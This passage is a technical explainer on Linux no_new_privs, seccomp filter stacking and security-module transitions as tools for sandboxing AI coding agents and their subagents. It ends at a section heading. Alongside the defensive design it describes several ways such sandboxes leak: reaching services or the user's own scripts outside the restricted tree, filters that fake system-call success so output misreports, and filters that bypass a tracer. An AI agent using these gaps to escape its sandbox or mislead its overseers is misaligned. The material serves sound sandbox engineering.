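# Linux restrictions that child processes inherit: no_new_privs, seccomp filters, and whether they bound subagents

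## Processes, privileges and the claim that a child never holds more than its parent

Linux lets a running program permanently give up certain privileges, which neither it nor any of its descendants can regain. Developers have long used this property to build sandboxes, which limit what a program can access, for web browsers and network servers. Developers of AI coding agents now use the same mechanisms, hoping that any program an agent starts will be able to do no more than the agent itself.

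Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to find out why a project's tests fail. The agent delegates running the tests to a subagent. The subagent asks to run `make test`, and the test script, part of which comes from a third-party package, starts several more programs. The developer has allowed the first agent to write only inside the project directory. She wants the same limit to apply to the test script, without having to read the script or trust the subagent's judgement.

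A language model produces only text, so an ordinary program, the harness, calls the model, carries out the tool calls it requests and adds their output to the next prompt. In Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, the harness gives the model a shell tool that starts new processes on the user's machine (Bolin, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, 2026). A subagent is an agent that another agent starts to do part of its task. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, each subagent has its own context window (the text the model works from), instructions and tool access, according to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*. This description does not require a subagent to be a separate process.

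### What a child process receives

A process is a running program together with its memory and the records that the kernel, the core of the operating system, keeps about it. A process can compute on its own memory freely. For nearly everything else, such as opening a file, connecting to another machine or starting another program, it must make a request to the kernel, called a system call. The kernel carries out the request or returns an error, depending largely on its records about the process.

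One of those records is the user ID, a number that stands for an account. The number 0 belongs to root, the administrator's account, for which the kernel skips most permission checks. Each process has several user IDs. According to the Linux manual page *credentials(7)*, the real user ID determines who owns the process, and the effective user ID determines what the process may do with shared resources. For files, Linux checks a separate ID, which normally equals the effective one. The saved user ID is a copy of the effective ID that the program started with, and it lets the program switch back after a temporary change.

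A process usually starts another program in two steps. It first calls fork, which creates a child process that duplicates the parent except in the ways listed in the Linux man-pages' *fork(2)*. For example, the child has its own process ID, its count of CPU time starts at zero, and it does not inherit the parent's timers or memory locks. It does inherit the parent's user IDs and copies of its file descriptors, the numbers by which a process refers to files it has already opened. Parent and child then share each open file, including its read position, so if the child reads a hundred bytes, the parent's next read begins a hundred bytes further on. The only real loss of permission on the list is direct access to hardware I/O ports, which a child has to request again if it needs it.

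The child then calls execve, which replaces its code and data with those of a new program file. The process keeps its process ID, parent and real user ID. Its file descriptors also stay open, unless the program marked them to close on execve. When a shell runs `make test`, it forks and the copy becomes `make`, which starts each compiler and test program the same way. So far, no child has any privilege that its parent lacked.

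### How a setuid program breaks the pattern

A program file has an owner, and it can carry a mark called the set-user-ID bit. When a process calls execve on a file with this bit, the kernel changes the effective user ID of the process to that of the file's owner, as the Linux man-pages' *EXECVE(2)* specifies. A file marked in this way is a setuid program. On most Linux systems the `passwd` command is one. Only root may write to the file that holds everyone's passwords in scrambled form, yet each user needs to be able to change one entry in it. The program file therefore belongs to root and carries the bit. For a user whose ID is 1000, the IDs change as follows:

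| Moment | Real ID | Effective ID | Saved ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's shell | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 |
| Its child, just after fork | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 |
| The same child, after execve of `passwd` | 1000 | 0 | 0 |

The process in the last row can write to almost any file on the machine, though its parent cannot. Under plain Unix inheritance, then, a child starts with its parent's privileges but can end up with more. The Linux kernel documentation's *No New Privileges Flag* states the same general rule and gives a second example, program files that carry Linux capabilities (the separate powers that together make up root's privileges).

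Unix deliberately lets a parent start a child with more privileges than its own. The parent still chooses the child's arguments and environment, and could try to use them to control the child. To guard against this, the component that loads shared libraries, for example, treats certain environment variables differently when the program is setuid. The kernel documentation describes such protections as "ad-hoc fixes". The kernel also ignores the set-user-ID bit altogether if the administrator has mounted the filesystem with an option that disables such bits, if a debugger is tracing the process, or if the process has the no_new_privs flag, which no process can clear once it is set.

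### The subset claim

The developer's wish can now take a more exact form. Let P(p, t) be the set of permissions that process p holds at time t, where a permission is an action on an object, such as reading a particular file. Suppose that process r takes on its restrictions at time t₀. The claim is that

P(d, t) ⊆ P(r, t₀)

for every later time t and for every descendant d that r starts after t₀, directly or through other processes. (This holds the access rules on the files themselves fixed. An owner who opens a file to everyone enlarges the permissions of parent and child alike.)

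The claim holds if a child's permissions lie within its parent's at the time of the fork and no process's permissions grow afterwards. Any descendant's current permissions then lie within those it started with, which lie within what its parent held at the fork, which lie within what the parent started with, and so on up to r. Fork meets the first condition because it copies the parent's permissions. Execve breaks the second, since the process in the table gained root's user ID during its own lifetime.

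The choice of t₀ matters because the claim fails if it compares parent and child at the same instant. If a parent opens a file, forks and then closes the file, the child still has it open. Likewise, a child inherits the restrictions its parent has at the time of the fork, and any the parent adds to itself later don't affect children already running. A harness that starts a helper program before restricting itself therefore leaves the helper unrestricted.

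No single Linux mechanism controls the whole of P, either. A system call typically has to pass several independent checks, and each inherited restriction governs one of them. Such a restriction can set an upper limit on what descendants do. If every descendant inherits a rule against opening network sockets and none can remove it, then no descendant can open one, even if it has become root through a setuid program. Descendants may still gain other permissions that the rule doesn't cover. A sandbox builder who wants something close to the full claim has to combine several restrictions and check what they leave uncovered.

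Whether a given mechanism gives the developer what she wants comes down to three questions.

A process can often undo an ordinary change of user ID. A setuid program, for example, may lower its effective ID to that of the user who started it and later raise it again from the saved ID. Lowering the ID this way is useful in a careful program but does not protect against a hostile one. According to the kernel documentation, a process can also gain permissions without calling execve, by receiving files that another process has already opened.

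A restriction may not cover every route to a resource. For example, a user can copy a file with either `cp` or `cat`. The `cp` command receives two file names and opens both files itself, so it needs permission to open any file the user might name. With `cat < source > copy`, the shell opens both files and passes the descriptors to `cat`. A rule that stops a newly started program from opening user files would therefore block `cp` but not `cat`, even though both commands produce the same copy.

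A subagent inherits these restrictions only if it descends from the restricted process. Descent depends on which process forked which, and it does not lapse when a parent exits. The orphaned child gets a new nominal parent and keeps its restrictions. But the tree of processes need not match the tree of agents. One agent can start another without a fork if the harness opens a second conversation with the model. A tool that the subagent uses may also run in a process that someone else started and that never inherited the restrictions. Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox covers only its own shell tool.

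### Permission and authority

The subset claim is about permissions, but the developer cares about something wider, usually called authority. *Paradigm Regained* (2003), a paper on access control by Miller and Shapiro, draws this distinction, adapting an earlier one by Bishop and Snyder. A program's permissions determine which actions it may perform on objects it can access directly. Its authority also includes the effects it can cause indirectly, through permitted interactions with other programs. In the paper's example, Alice may read the file `/etc/passwd` and Bob may not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has authority to read the file, and neither has broken a rule.

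The same thing happens on an ordinary Linux machine. Suppose a restricted process may not read a system log, but a logging service that has been running since the machine started may read it and answers queries over a local socket. The process sends a query and receives the text. The kernel's checks were all correct, since the process wrote to a socket it was allowed to use and the service read a file it was allowed to read. Miller and Shapiro trace Bob's authority to Alice's permission to read the file, her permission to talk to him and her practice of passing the text on. A restriction on the Linux process can cut the channel to the service, but it can't change what the service may read or how it responds to other callers.

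Authority is harder to bound than permission because it depends on how programs behave. Current permissions determine whether Bob may read a file now, but whether he will ever be able to read it is in general unpredictable, so Miller and Shapiro settle for a cautious bound that gives either "no" or "maybe". An analysis based only on permissions has to treat every program as hostile, which means that anyone who can start `passwd` might gain control of the whole password file. Analyzing the code of `passwd` as well gives a much tighter bound, that the user can change one password, but this bound depends on the code being correct. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal definitions of these bounds using a small model programming language. Miller and Shapiro's analysis leaves out covert channels, such as one program signalling another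 by varying how long it takes to do something.

If a child's permissions are a subset of its parent's, the same is largely true of its authority, because the parent can reach any service that the child can reach, over the same channel and with the same request. The argument fails if the service treats callers differently, for instance by process ID, or if the child has information that the parent lacks. Miller and Shapiro treat access to data as a matter of knowledge, so a program that can compute a private key has it. Similarly, a child that receives a password from outside can use it with any service it can contact, without any change to the kernel's records about the child.

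Even where the subset relation carries over to authority, it may not achieve what the user wanted. Suppose she wanted to keep both agents off the network, but both can reach a local service that fetches web pages on request. Both can then use the network through that service, even though the child can do nothing that its parent can't.

Permissions also depend on which system's rules apply. Miller and Shapiro define a subject as the smallest unit of computation to which a system can give separate access rights. For the Linux kernel, that unit is a process or, strictly, one of its threads. For a harness, it can be a subagent. If a harness withholds its file-writing tool from one subagent, that subagent lacks a permission under the harness's rules. The kernel still allows the harness process to write the file, and only the harness's own code prevents it from doing so for this subagent. A parent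 agent and its subagent can therefore have different permissions in the harness's configuration while the kernel applies one set of permissions to the single process that runs both.

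## The no_new_privs flag and a restricted shell that runs sudo

The no_new_privs flag prevents setuid programs from making the subset claim false. Even an unprivileged process can set the flag, and its descendants inherit it.

Suppose the developer's harness runs each of the agent's commands through a launcher, which sets `no_new_privs` and then calls `execve` to replace itself with a shell. The developer's user ID is 1000, and the test script contains the line `sudo make install`. `sudo` is a setuid program owned by root. Normally it checks whether the administrator allows this user to run the command and, if so, runs it as root.

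### From prctl to sudo

The launcher calls `prctl(PR_SET_NO_NEW_PRIVS, 1, 0, 0, 0)`, which changes a setting of the calling thread. In kernel developer Andy Lutomirski's patch, *Add PR_{GET,SET}_NO_NEW_PRIVS to prevent execve from granting privs* (2012), the kernel checks that the value after the option's name is 1 and the rest are 0, then sets a single bit in its record of the thread. Any other value, including 0, produces an error, so this call cannot clear the bit.

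The launcher then uses `execve` to replace itself with the shell, and the bit stays set. When the shell reaches the `sudo` line, it forks, and the kernel copies the bit to the child process.

Next the child calls execve on `sudo`. The kernel starts with the process's current effective user ID, 1000. Without the flag, it would then find the set-user-ID bit on the file and change the ID to 0, but with the flag it skips this step. Later in the same execve, the kernel compares the user ID and Linux capabilities that the new program would receive with those the process had before. It would cut back any excess, but in this case there is none.

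The execve succeeds, but `sudo` runs as user 1000, can't become root, and exits with an error, so `make install` never starts.

| Moment | Real, effective and saved ID | Linux capabilities | no_new_privs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launcher at the start | 1000, 1000, 1000 | none | 0 |
| Launcher after prctl | 1000, 1000, 1000 | none | 1 |
| Shell's child after fork | 1000, 1000, 1000 | none | 1 |
| Same child after execve of `sudo` | 1000, 1000, 1000 | none | 1 |
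| For comparison: `sudo` started without the flag | 1000, 0, 0 | normally all of root's | 0 |

The developer can check the last two columns from outside. The kernel provides a text file for each process at `/proc/PID/status`, where PID is the process ID. According to the Linux man-pages' *PR_SET_NO_NEW_PRIVS(2const)* (2026), this file has had a `NoNewPrivs` line since Linux 4.10. That line reads 1 for the shell and everything the shell starts. Other lines give the user IDs and the Linux capabilities.

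Cook (2012), in *keeping your process unprivileged*, ran much the same experiment with `ping`, which was then a setuid program because it needed root's privileges to open a raw network socket. His helper set the flag and started `ping`, which printed "icmp open socket: Operation not permitted". The execve had succeeded, and the error came from `ping` itself and did not mention the flag. Someone who sees such a message in an agent's output could easily suspect a faulty installation, but the `NoNewPrivs` line would show whether the flag was set.

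Each thread has its own no_new_privs flag, and a child process inherits it from the thread that called fork. If a multithreaded harness sets the flag in one thread and starts its tools from another, the tools run without it. A separate single-threaded launcher avoids this mistake.

### What execve may no longer grant

The Linux kernel documentation states the flag's effect as a promise about execve: the call will not give a process the power to do anything that it could not have done without the call. The promise covers three sources of privilege:

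- The set-user-ID bit, and the set-group-ID bit that does the same for groups, no longer change the IDs of the process.
- File capabilities, which an administrator can attach to a program file, no longer add anything to the process's permitted set, the list of Linux capabilities that it may use.
- Security modules such as SELinux and AppArmor, which enforce an administrator's policy on top of the ordinary permission checks, may not relax their constraints on the process.

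For the subset claim, this means that a process's permissions can no longer grow through execve, though they may still grow in other ways.

The flag prevents a process from gaining privileges through execve but doesn't remove those it already has. If the launcher had been running as root, `sudo` would have run as root too, with or without the flag. The kernel has sometimes been stricter than its documentation. Kellermann (2025), in *security/commoncap*, reported that a process with the flag and with different real and effective IDs loses its effective ID at execve. This happens because the check in Lutomirski's patch compares the new effective ID with the old *real* ID, so it treats a difference that existed before the call as a gain. Biederman (2025), in *exec*, proposed a correction, and Kellermann reported in June 2025 that it solved his problem.

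### How a restriction can become an attack

Linux needed the no_new_privs flag before it could let ordinary users restrict their own programs, because those users can also start setuid programs. Although a restriction only takes power away, it may make a setuid program dangerous by disabling something the program relies on.

The standard example is a bug that came to light in June 2000. Sendmail, a mail server, was a setuid program that began with root's privileges and gave them up before doing work for the user. Linux kernels up to version 2.2.15 let an ordinary user withhold individual Linux capabilities from the programs she started, including setuid programs. One of these was CAP_SETUID, the power to change user IDs freely. According to the Sendmail Security Team's *Sendmail Workaround for Linux Capabilities Bug* (2000), this changed the meaning of the system call that sendmail used to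 drop root:

| | Real ID | Effective ID | Saved ID | Result of the call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before `setuid(1000)` | 1000 | 0 | 0 | |
| After it, with CAP_SETUID | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 | success |
| After it, without CAP_SETUID | 1000 | 1000 | 0 | success |

In the last row, the process can switch back to root at any time because its saved ID is still 0. Sendmail continued as though it had given up root permanently, and a local user could exploit this to become root. Linux 2.2.16 fixed the kernel bug. Sendmail 8.10.2 also began trying to switch back to root right after dropping it, and refused to run if that worked. The Sendmail team warned that other setuid programs were probably vulnerable to the same attack.

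In a 2011 discussion of system call filters, Linus Torvalds, who leads kernel development, pointed out that some programs call setuid without checking whether it worked. Lang (2011) replied that he believed sendmail had once had this flaw. According to the Sendmail team, however, the call reported success, so checking the result would not have been enough. Either way, programs that handle user IDs are fragile. *Setuid Demystified*, by Chen, Wagner and Dean, describes the system calls that change these IDs as poorly designed and widely misunderstood, and traces many vulnerabilities to their misuse.

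Seccomp filters would have let users carry out the same attack much more precisely. A seccomp filter is a small program that the kernel runs on each system call a process makes. It can allow or block the call, or make it return a result without carrying it out. The *seccomp(2)* man page describes how a user could install a filter that makes setuid return 0, the code for success, and then start a setuid program. When the program asks to drop root, it receives the 0 and continues with all of root's privileges, doing things its author considered safe only for an ordinary user. Even sendmail's extra test would not help, because a filter can examine a call's arguments and could also fake the failure that the test expects.

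The same reasoning had long kept ordinary users from calling chroot, which changes the directory a process sees as the top of the filesystem. Otherwise, a user could put her own `/etc/passwd` in a directory, call chroot to make that directory the top, and start a setuid program that trusted the file.

In January 2012, kernel developers discussed Will Drewry's proposal to add seccomp filters. One suggestion was to make execve fail whenever a filtered process tried to start a setuid program. Torvalds (2012) replied that the problem went well beyond filters and proposed a general flag that would stop a process from escalating its privileges. With the flag set, the kernel could let ordinary users install filters, call chroot and do other things that are dangerous mainly because they can mislead privileged programs. Lutomirski posted a first version of the flag the same day.

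A few days later Lutomirski (2012) explained how the flag would stop attacks like the one on sendmail. Such an attack changes something that persists when a program gains privilege, then exploits that program. If execve can't grant privilege, there is no such program to exploit. The attacker can still install a filter that breaks `sudo`, but the broken `sudo` will run with only the attacker's privileges.

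The flag and seccomp filters arrived in Linux 3.5, in 2012. The kernel accepts a filter from a thread only if the thread has the flag set or holds CAP_SYS_ADMIN, a broad administrative capability, in its user namespace. A coding agent's harness running as an ordinary user can therefore set the flag and put a filter on the commands it starts. The relaxation for chroot remained only a suggestion in the documentation.

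### What the flag leaves alone

Torvalds wanted the flag to lock a process into its current privileges, and opposed letting the process change its user ID even to drop a privilege. Casey Schaufler, another developer, agreed, arguing that dropping a privilege can be as dangerous as gaining one. Lutomirski asked for a plausible attack that blocking calls that change the user ID would prevent. He said he couldn't think of one, since the flag already ruled out attacks like the sendmail one.

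The kernel follows Lutomirski's design. A process with the flag can still use setuid and related calls under the usual rules, so one that runs as root can become any other user, and one that kept 0 as its saved ID can return to root. According to a comment in the patch, programs should drop unwanted privileges themselves. A harness that starts with more privileges than its child processes should inherit therefore has to drop the extra ones separately. The flag also doesn't stop a process from receiving files that another process has opened.

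The flag also doesn't separate a process from the same user's other processes. Alan Cox, who had fixed the kernel bug behind the sendmail attack, objected in 2012 that a process with the flag could use ptrace, the system call behind debuggers, to act through another of the user's processes, or could alter files that the other process was using. Lutomirski (2012) answered that both were possible without the flag too, and that neither gave anyone privileges they didn't already have. He didn't intend the flag as a sandbox, and considered it alone "at best a small reduction in attack surface." He suggested combining it with seccomp to block ptrace and other unwanted access.

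His answer is right about privilege escalation, but it leaves a problem for the developer in the example. The flag stops the agent's shell from reaching root, but she can still type `sudo` in her own terminal. If the agent's shell can change a script that she later runs there, the altered script will run without the flag. According to the kernel documentation, this gap closes only if every process with her user ID has the flag. Otherwise, an attacker can take over a process that lacks it and exploit a setuid program from there. In Miller and Shapiro's terms, the flag limits the permissions that the agent's shell can gain through execve, but the shell's authority still depends on what it can do to her other programs.

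### Turning the flag on for services and containers

On most Linux distributions, systemd starts and supervises background services. An administrator can set the flag on a service by writing `NoNewPrivileges=yes` in its configuration file, and systemd sets it on some services automatically. In *selinux*, a 2017 change to the SELinux module, the SELinux developer Smalley listed nine other options that turned the flag on if the service ran without CAP_SYS_ADMIN. Among them were `SystemCallFilter=`, which restricts system calls, and `RestrictAddressFamilies=`, which restricts the kinds of socket a service may open. Both use seccomp filters, which a process without CAP_SYS_ADMIN can install only if the flag is set.

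Container tools let the operator choose whether to set the flag. Docker's `no-new-privileges` security option is off by default. In Kubernetes, which manages containers across many machines, setting the `allowPrivilegeEscalation` field to false turns the flag on, and omitting the field leaves the flag off. Setting the field to true grants no privileges by itself, but lets setuid programs work as usual. In both systems, the flag doesn't remove privileges that the container's first process already has. If that process starts as root inside the container, it and its children can stay root there.

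### When a security module changes its policy at execve

SELinux and AppArmor give each process a label that determines which of the administrator's rules apply to it. The relevant part of an SELinux label is called a domain, and AppArmor uses the name of a profile. Both modules can change the label at execve, which is called a transition. For example, a policy might give a service launcher broad access but allow the mail server it starts to access only mail.

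A transition can tighten the rules, as in this example, or loosen them. Most do both. The mail server may lose access to most files but gain the right to use a network port closed to the launcher. The kernel has no general way to rank two labels, so a module that must never relax its constraints may have to refuse useful transitions along with harmful ones. The kernel documentation therefore warns that security modules might also fail to tighten their constraints at execve once a process has the flag. If the launcher sets the flag before starting the mail server, the server may keep the launcher's broad access. The promise about execve still holds because the server gains nothing, but the server has more access than the administrator intended. Cox also warned that the flag could open a security hole in this way.

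Under Lutomirski's patch, execve failed if a program with the no_new_privs flag explicitly requested a new SELinux domain. If the policy specified an automatic transition, the new program stayed in the old domain. AppArmor couldn't handle the flag at first, and Lutomirski asked for help from someone who understood that module.

SELinux has since loosened its rule twice. The first change, by Smalley, permitted a transition if the policy ensured that the new domain's permissions were a subset of the old one's. This preserved the flag's guarantee but was hard to use because, as Smalley explained in the 2017 patch, a launcher would have needed every permission of every service below it, which would defeat the purpose of separate domains. Meanwhile, systemd was setting the flag on more and more services, which broke their transitions, and packagers were switching off systemd's protections to restore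 the transitions. The 2017 change lets a policy writer permit a transition between two named domains under the flag, even if the new domain has permissions that the old one lacked. Red Hat's *Define nnp_nosuid_transition policy capability* records that the policy for Red Hat Enterprise Linux 7 adopted this option.

Smalley also warned of a risk similar to the sendmail problem. If a transition under the flag gives a program more permissions, a process in the old domain can first install a seccomp filter and use it to subvert that program. If a system's policy permits such transitions, the third part of the promise depends on the policy's author. The first two parts are unaffected, and `sudo` still runs as user 1000.

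AppArmor has no such override. Its developer John Johansen describes how its rule changed in *Attempting FullSystemPolicy with Ubuntu 18.04.2 LTS* (2019). Kernels from 3.5 to 4.12 let a process with the flag move from no profile to one. Versions 4.13 to 4.16 also let it add profiles to those it already had, forming a "stack" in which the process can do only what every profile allows. From version 4.17, AppArmor compares the new label with the one in force when the process set the flag, rather than with its current label.

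Under this last rule, a subagent's process can start another process with write access that it lacks itself. Suppose a main agent's process has a profile called `agent`, which allows writing to the project's `source` and `docs` directories, and sets the flag. It starts a process for a subagent under `agent` stacked with `code`, which allows writing only to `source`. The subagent's process then starts another under `agent` stacked with `docs`, which allows writing only to `docs`. If the profiles call for this transition, AppArmor permits it, because the new stack still includes `agent`. The third process can then write to the `docs` directory, although its parent could not.

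| Process | AppArmor label | May write to |
|---|---|---|
| Main agent | `agent` | `source`, `docs` |
| Subagent | `agent` and `code` | `source` |
| Program the subagent starts | `agent` and `docs` | `docs` |

The subset claim still holds because it compares every descendant with the process that took on the restriction. The stronger claim, that no child ever holds more privilege than its immediate parent, is false.

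Biederman (2021) considered this a bug. He read the documentation as a promise that no execve call would add permissions, and he sent a patch to make AppArmor compare each new label with the current one. Under his rule, AppArmor would refuse the last transition in the example. He also doubted that AppArmor could reliably record the label in force when a process sets the flag, because the module does not check for the flag until the process first attempts a transition. Johansen replied that the delay did no harm, because the label could not have changed in the meantime, and that the stricter rule would break several existing uses. Biederman has the better reading of the documentation, which compares what a process can do with and without a particular execve call. Johansen's rule still sets a firm upper limit, but a sandbox builder who wants each subagent to stay within the limits of the agent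 directly above it has to write profiles that never require a transition like the last one in the example.

Stacking also helps when AppArmor blocks a move to a tighter profile. In November 2025 a user asked why AppArmor had stopped systemd from starting a network program even though the profile seemed to allow it. Johansen (2025), in *Deny messages for systemd rule*, answered that the process had no_new_privs set and that AppArmor couldn't prove that the new profile granted nothing extra. He advised a transition that keeps the original profile and adds the new one. Both profiles then restrict the new program, so the administrator has to make the old one broad enough for everything the program needs.

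## Seccomp filters that every descendant keeps

The no_new_privs flag leaves a process with the privileges it already has. The developer's launcher can also install a seccomp filter to permanently block particular system calls, such as those that open internet sockets, for itself and all its descendants.

Kerrisk (2018), in *Using seccomp to limit the kernel attack surface*, traces seccomp, short for "secure computing", to Linux 2.6.12 in 2005, which offered only strict mode. A process in strict mode could read and write files it had already opened, return from a signal handler and exit. If it tried anything else, the kernel killed it. The mode suited programs that did nothing but compute on untrusted code. Inheritance didn't matter, because a process in strict mode can't call fork or execve. Linux 3.5 added filters in 2012, which let each program choose which system calls to give up. A filtered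 process may still be able to start other programs, so the filter has to apply to those programs too.

### How a filter examines a system call

A filter is a short program in BPF (Berkeley Packet Filter), a simple instruction set that network tools had long used to select packets. When a filtered process makes a system call, the kernel fills in a 64-byte record, `struct seccomp_data`, and runs the filter on it. The table shows the record's contents for `socket(AF_INET, SOCK_STREAM, 0)`, which creates a TCP socket, on an ordinary 64-bit PC.

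| Field | Content | Value for this call |
|---|---|---|
| `nr` | Number of the system call | 41 |
| `arch` | Code for the processor architecture, which determines what the numbers mean | 0xC000003E (x86-64) |
| `instruction_pointer` | Address of the machine instruction that made the call | varies |
| `args[0]` to `args[5]` | Up to six arguments, as plain numbers | 2, 1, 0, rest unused |

The filter can load these numbers, do arithmetic on them, compare them and jump to a later instruction. It can't jump backward, so it always finishes. It ends by returning the action the kernel should take on the call. When a process submits a filter, the kernel checks every instruction and rejects the filter if it would read outside the record.

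Suppose the developer wants to keep the agent's commands off the internet. Her launcher could install a filter of about a dozen instructions that works as follows:

1. Load `arch`. If it isn't the code for x86-64, kill the process.
2. Load `nr`. If it is 0x40000000 or higher, kill the process.
3. If `nr` isn't 41, allow the call.
4. Load the lower 32 bits of `args[0]`, which give the type of network. If they equal 2 or 10, the codes for the two versions of the internet protocol, refuse the call with the error "permission denied".
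5. Otherwise, allow the call.

Steps 1 and 2 guard against alternative ways of numbering system calls. Step 4 loads only half of the argument because, as the Linux man-pages explain, the filter often receives parts of an argument that the kernel ignores. For example, the socket call takes the network type as a 32-bit number and discards the upper half of the 64-bit register. A filter that compared all 64 bits could fail to recognize an internet socket because of the discarded bits.

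### Installation and inheritance

The launcher first sets no_new_privs, since the kernel would otherwise demand CAP_SYS_ADMIN. It then passes the filter to the `seccomp` system call and uses execve to become the shell. The Linux man-pages contain a small program that does the same with a filter against one system call of the user's choice. In their example runs, it starts `whoami`, which prints the user's name, under three different filters:

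- With execve refused, `whoami` never starts.
- With write refused, `whoami` starts but prints nothing, because the filter stays in force after execve has replaced the launcher's code.
- With preadv refused, `whoami` prints the name as usual, because it doesn't use that call.

The Linux kernel implements seccomp in *linux/kernel/seccomp.c*. The kernel's record of each thread points to the last filter that the thread installed or inherited, and each filter points to the one before it. Fork copies the thread's pointer to the child, so parent and child start with the same list. If each then adds a filter, their lists begin with different filters but share the older ones. The kernel never edits a filter that a thread already uses.

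The kernel also offers no way to remove a filter. The `seccomp` system call has four operations. One turns on strict mode, one adds a filter, and the other two only report what the kernel supports. A thread in filter mode can't switch to strict mode or turn seccomp off, and the kernel releases the thread's filters only when the thread exits.

Seccomp filters therefore have monotone inheritance, meaning that a child starts with every filter its parent had at the time of the fork and can only add more. This is a stronger guarantee than AppArmor's rule under no_new_privs, which could let a process gain write access that its immediate parent lacked.

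The developer can check from outside a process whether it has a filter. The `Seccomp` line in `/proc/PID/status` reads 2 for a process with a filter and 0 for a process without seccomp. It doesn't show which calls the filter refuses. Since Linux 4.4, a debugger can read the filter itself, but only if the debugger has CAP_SYS_ADMIN and is not under seccomp restrictions.

Each filter can have at most 4,096 instructions, and the whole list at most 32,768, counting four extra for every filter already in place. That leaves room for seven filters of the maximum size, or more than two thousand as short as the developer's. If a new filter would exceed the limit, the kernel rejects it and keeps the old ones. A launcher that ignores the error would start a subagent's commands under the inherited restrictions but without the ones the developer wanted to add.

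### Why a later filter can't restore a call

A filter can return one of eight actions. The table lists them from highest precedence to lowest, without the `SECCOMP_RET_` prefix their names have in code.

| Action | Effect | Does the requested call run? |
|---|---|---|
| `KILL_PROCESS` | Ends the whole process | No |
| `KILL_THREAD` | Ends only the thread that made the call | No |
| `TRAP` | Sends the thread a signal, which the program can handle | No |
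| `ERRNO` | Returns an error number that the filter specifies | No |
| `USER_NOTIF` | Passes the call to a supervisor process | The supervisor decides |
| `TRACE` | Notifies a process that is tracing the caller, as a debugger does | The tracer decides |
| `LOG` | Records the call in the system's log | Yes |
| `ALLOW` | None | Yes |

If a process has several filters, the kernel runs all of them, newest first, and applies the action with the highest precedence. It starts from `ALLOW` and replaces that action only when a filter returns one with higher precedence. A single refusal therefore blocks a call even if every other filter allows it.

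Let Aᵢ be the set of system calls, including their arguments, for which filter i returns `ALLOW`. A process with n filters can make a call outright only if every filter allows it, so the permitted set is

A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ

A new filter intersects this set with one more, Aₙ₊₁, so the result can never be larger than before. Each filter's set stays fixed because the filter's return value depends only on the record for the current call. The same argument works if "allowed" includes `LOG`, which also lets the call run.

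The kernel can guarantee this without comparing a new filter with the old ones. A child may install a filter that allows everything, but that filter will have no effect. AppArmor's stacked profiles avoid a comparison in the same way.

The kernel also uses the intersection to save time. For each filter, it keeps a list of calls that the filter and all its predecessors allow regardless of their arguments. When a process adds a filter, the kernel copies the previous list and can only remove calls from it. A comment in the kernel's source gives the reason: "The new filter must be as restrictive as the last." The kernel lets a call on the current list through without running any filters. The source code has one exception to filtering, which always allows the `uprobe` and `uretprobe` calls that the kernel's own tracing tools insert into programs.

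Now suppose that the agent's shell starts a launcher for a subagent, and that this launcher adds a second filter. The parent's filter refuses internet sockets with an error and allows the rest. The child's filter allows sockets but kills the process if it calls ptrace. For the three calls below, the combined effect is as follows:

| System call | Parent's filter | Child's filter | Result for the parent | Result for the child |
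|---|---|---|---|---|
| `socket`, for the internet | `ERRNO` | `ALLOW` | Error | Error |
| `ptrace` | `ALLOW` | `KILL_PROCESS` | Allowed | Process killed |
| `read` | `ALLOW` | `ALLOW` | Allowed | Allowed |

The subagent's process can't open an internet socket even though its own filter would permit one. It also can no longer use `ptrace`, though its parent still can. A child of this process would start with both filters. "Allowed" means only that seccomp lets the call through. The kernel still applies its usual permission checks, so an allowed `read` fails if the process hasn't opened the file for reading.

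To add the second filter, the subagent's launcher had to call `seccomp` or the older `prctl`, so the parent's filter had to allow at least one of them. If a filter blocks both, no descendant, including a subagent's launcher, can add another filter to tighten the restrictions. Blocking both also breaks programs that sandbox themselves, as some web browsers do.

### When the outcome depends on more than the filters

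The intersection determines which calls run outright, but a newer filter can change the result a program receives for a blocked call. If two filters return `ERRNO`, the program receives the number from the newer one, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*. That number can be 0, which programs treat as success. In the example, the child's filter could therefore replace the parent's "permission denied" with a 0. The program would then treat 0 as the descriptor of a new socket, though the kernel had created none.

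Under no_new_privs, a descendant that installs a filter to fake a system call's result can affect only itself and its own descendants, but the developer may still read their output. For example, if a subagent's filter makes a call that changes file permissions return 0 without running, a test script can report that it protected a file when it didn't.

Two of the seccomp actions leave the decision to another process, which may decide differently from one call to the next. With `USER_NOTIF`, a supervisor outside the sandbox can refuse the call, act itself and report a result, or tell the kernel to continue. `TRACE` gives a tracer a similar choice. If no supervisor or tracer is attached, the call fails with `ENOSYS`, the error for a system call the kernel doesn't have.

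Stacking filters can also prevent a tracer from deciding whether a call runs. `USER_NOTIF` has higher precedence than `TRACE`, so if an older filter sends a call to the tracer and a newer one sends it to a supervisor, only the supervisor is notified. According to a warning in Android's copy of the kernel source, the supervisor can then let the call run. A descendant that is allowed to install such a filter and choose its supervisor can therefore bypass the tracer. The warning describes the same problem for two filters that both use `USER_NOTIF`, since the newer one takes precedence. The Linux kernel now prevents this second case by refusing to attach a supervisor to a new filter if an older filter on the same list already has one.

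A builder can avoid both problems for the most important rules by having the filter block the call directly, because `ERRNO` and the actions above it take precedence over `USER_NOTIF` and `TRACE`. If a sandbox depends on a tracer, its filter should also block attempts to attach a new supervisor. It can detect them by checking the `seccomp` call's arguments for the flag that requests a supervisor. The older `prctl` interface has no such flag.

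A tracer can change the number and arguments of the system call it was notified about. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the kernel doesn't run the filters again afterwards, so sandboxes must not allow ptrace, even between sandboxed processes, "without extreme care". The Linux man-pages give the same warning, but only for kernels before 4.8.

The source code shows that the manual is right. After the tracer acts, the kernel rereads the call's number and arguments, runs every filter again, and skips the call if the filters block it. Cook (2016) added this second check in *seccomp* because a tracer could otherwise change a permitted call into one that the filters should block. The documentation still contains the sentence that his change made obsolete.

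If the second check also returns `TRACE`, the kernel carries out the call without notifying the tracer again. A tracer can therefore replace one call with another for which the filters also return `TRACE`, but it can't make the kernel run a call that the filters block, such as the internet socket in the example. The advice against ptrace still matters for a sandbox that uses `TRACE`, because whichever process traces the caller can approve these calls.

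### File paths and other information outside the record

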